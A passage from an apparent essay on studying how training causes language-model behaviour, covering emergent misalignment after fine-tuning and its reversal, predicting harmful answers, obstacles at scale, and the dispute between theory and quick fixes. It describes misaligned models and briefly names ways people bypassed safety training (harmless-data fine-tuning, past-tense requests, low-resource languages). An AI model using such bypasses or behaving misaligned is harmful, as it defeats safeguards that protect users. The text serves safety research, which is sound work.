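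The paper also reports that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning can reverse the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such results. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but largely because the answers in the datasets differed in length. When the lengths were matched and the content was unchanged, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This doesn't prove that length explains OpenAI's result, but it shows that a comparison of good and bad data can fail Woodward's fourth condition, because the answers may differ in more than their quality.

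Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards, and could predict 20% to 50% of the variation. But they needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit the prediction, so their method can identify which questions will bring out the worst answers but can't predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

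### Obstacles at scale

Comparing 50 runs under each of two settings requires 100 full training runs, which nobody could afford for the largest models. Researchers can more easily repeat fine-tuning, as they did in both of the large-model cases above. They can also experiment on small models and hope that the results apply to larger ones. The weights that Wang and colleagues calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and to some extent in a model from a different family. But small models don't always predict a larger model's behavior well. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a large model's intermediate checkpoints predict what it will memorize better than fully trained smaller models do.

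To use susceptibilities or influence functions, researchers need the training examples, and for many models only the developer has them. An outsider who fine-tunes such a model can change the new data but not the data that shaped its earlier behavior.

Large models also go through several stages of training, any of which may cause a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues note that each stage could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias from the one before. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with versions from before any instruction or safety training. The harmfulness of the two versions' answers to each question correlated modestly, at about 0.3 on average. Fine-tuning may therefore partly uncover what an earlier stage taught. If so, we would need to vary the earlier stage as well as the fine-tuning data, since the effect of one could depend on the other.

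The lack of identified algorithms is harder to fix with money or access. For most behaviours of large models, researchers can describe what the model does but not which algorithm it uses. They can still run the same tests on behaviours, but a success would not show whether the model learned the intended algorithm or another that behaves the same way on the test.

### The dispute over priorities

Researchers disagree about whether this effort is worthwhile. Simon and colleagues report that mechanistic interpretability has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that solve particular problems. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations, including the ambitious and pragmatic ones and two concerned with training, one on how models learn and the other on the causes of their behaviour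 over time.

The pragmatic camp can point out that an intervention often works without explaining where the problem came from. For the biased reward models, for example, a method called SteerRM adjusts the finished model using features from a sparse autoencoder, without retraining. Its best reported gain on the hardest comparisons was 13.2 points, close to the 14.2 points that Wang and colleagues got by reweighting the data, although the two methods used different models. Someone who only wants a less biased reward model has little reason to find out where the bias came from.

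Some people go further and say that AI needs no deeper theory as long as experiments, benchmarks and later fixes keep improving the systems. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach has been very successful, but reply that without a theory, developers can't anticipate failures, and a fix that works at one scale may not work at the next. Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that produced mostly white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which changed the images but left the bias in the model.

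They also compare AI to early aviation, which became predictable engineering only after aerodynamic theory was developed. The comparison also partly supports the opposing view, since aircraft flew before anyone had the full theory. The Wright brothers relied on careful tables of lift and drag from wind tunnel experiments. Tables of how often each training setup produces each algorithm might be similarly useful long before anyone can derive those frequencies from theory.

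In AI safety, the argument for fixing models after training is more urgent because companies are already releasing them. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary and want to supplement rather than replace them, but they blame many recurring failures on habitual reliance on such fixes. They cite studies in which people bypassed safety training by fine-tuning on harmless data, putting a request in the past tense, or using a language with little training data. These studies are good evidence that current fixes are fragile, but weaker evidence for studying training, since nobody has yet used a theory of training to produce a model that resists all of these methods.

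Another objection is that neural networks are too complicated or too random for a theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that an approximate theory can still make useful predictions. Simon and colleagues concede that explaining a large language model from first principles will take a long time, but they expect theories of small parts of the process to be useful in the meantime. One such theory gives a rule for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider, so that developers can tune it on a small model and use it on a large one.

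Simon and colleagues respond to the complaint that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success. They say that the large models worth explaining are recent, that far more people now work on the problem, and that other major sciences also took decades. These are reasons to keep trying, but they don't show that the effort is succeeding.

A newer objection is that AI systems will soon do this research. Simon and colleagues expect progress to come from people working with AI, at least for a transitional period, and say that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. Biderman and colleagues worry that automated research could produce better models faster without anyone understanding why they fail. An explanation from an AI system would have to pass the same test as one from a person. If the system explains why networks learn to nest, it should also be able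 to predict, before training, which data will make them count instead.
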